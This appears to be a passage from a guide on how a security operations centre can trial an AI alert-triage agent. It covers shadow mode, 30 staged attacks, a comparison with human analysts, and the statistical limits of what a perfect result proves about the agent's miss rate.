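A single SOC can't run the full study, but it can run a small version during a trial. It should first agree the terms with the seller in writing, including that the seller will not choose the alerts or learn when the attacks will happen.

| When | What the SOC does |
|---|---|
| Before the trial | Writes down the measures and the number of missed attacks it would accept |
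| Days 1–5 | Connects the agent with permission to read but not act, times analysts on 100 ordinary alerts, and repairs its noisiest rule |
| Days 6–25 | Runs the agent in shadow mode and stages 30 attacks |
| Days 26–30 | Reviews disagreements blind and works out hours and cost |

Timing 100 alerts at 10 minutes each takes about 17 hours. The engineer runs the repaired rule beside the old one, so the SOC can see how much of the improvement it could get without buying anything.

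A colleague outside the SOC, or a hired testing company, can stage the attacks. Caldera, the software MITRE uses in its own evaluations, is free and automates many of the steps. Ten kinds of attack with three variants each would give a reasonable mix, staged at a rate of one or two a day. The mix should include quiet intrusions through stolen accounts, like the Toronto login, as well as noisy scans.

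During the same weeks, analysts should handle some alerts using the agent's reports and record how long that takes, including any work they redo. The SOC should also send ten alerts through the agent five times each to see how often the verdict changes.

Thirty attacks are enough to reject a bad agent. One that misses 40% of attacks has practically no chance of catching all 30, and one that misses 10% has about a 4% chance. But an agent that misses 5% will catch them all about a fifth of the time, so a perfect result does not prove that the agent can safely close alerts alone. It is even weaker evidence about each kind of attack, since catching three out of three is compatible with a miss rate above 60%.

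The SOC should score its own analysts on the same 30 attacks. If the agent misses three and the analysts miss nine, the agent may be worth buying, especially if it catches most of the nine. If the analysts miss only one, the SOC would do better to use the agent as an assistant and let people decide which alerts to close.

A SOC that buys the agent can keep staging attacks. If it staged two a week and the agent missed none of the 104 in a year, the upper limit on the agent's miss rate would fall to about 3%. That limit would apply to the agent's average miss rate over the year, not to the version the seller installed last week.
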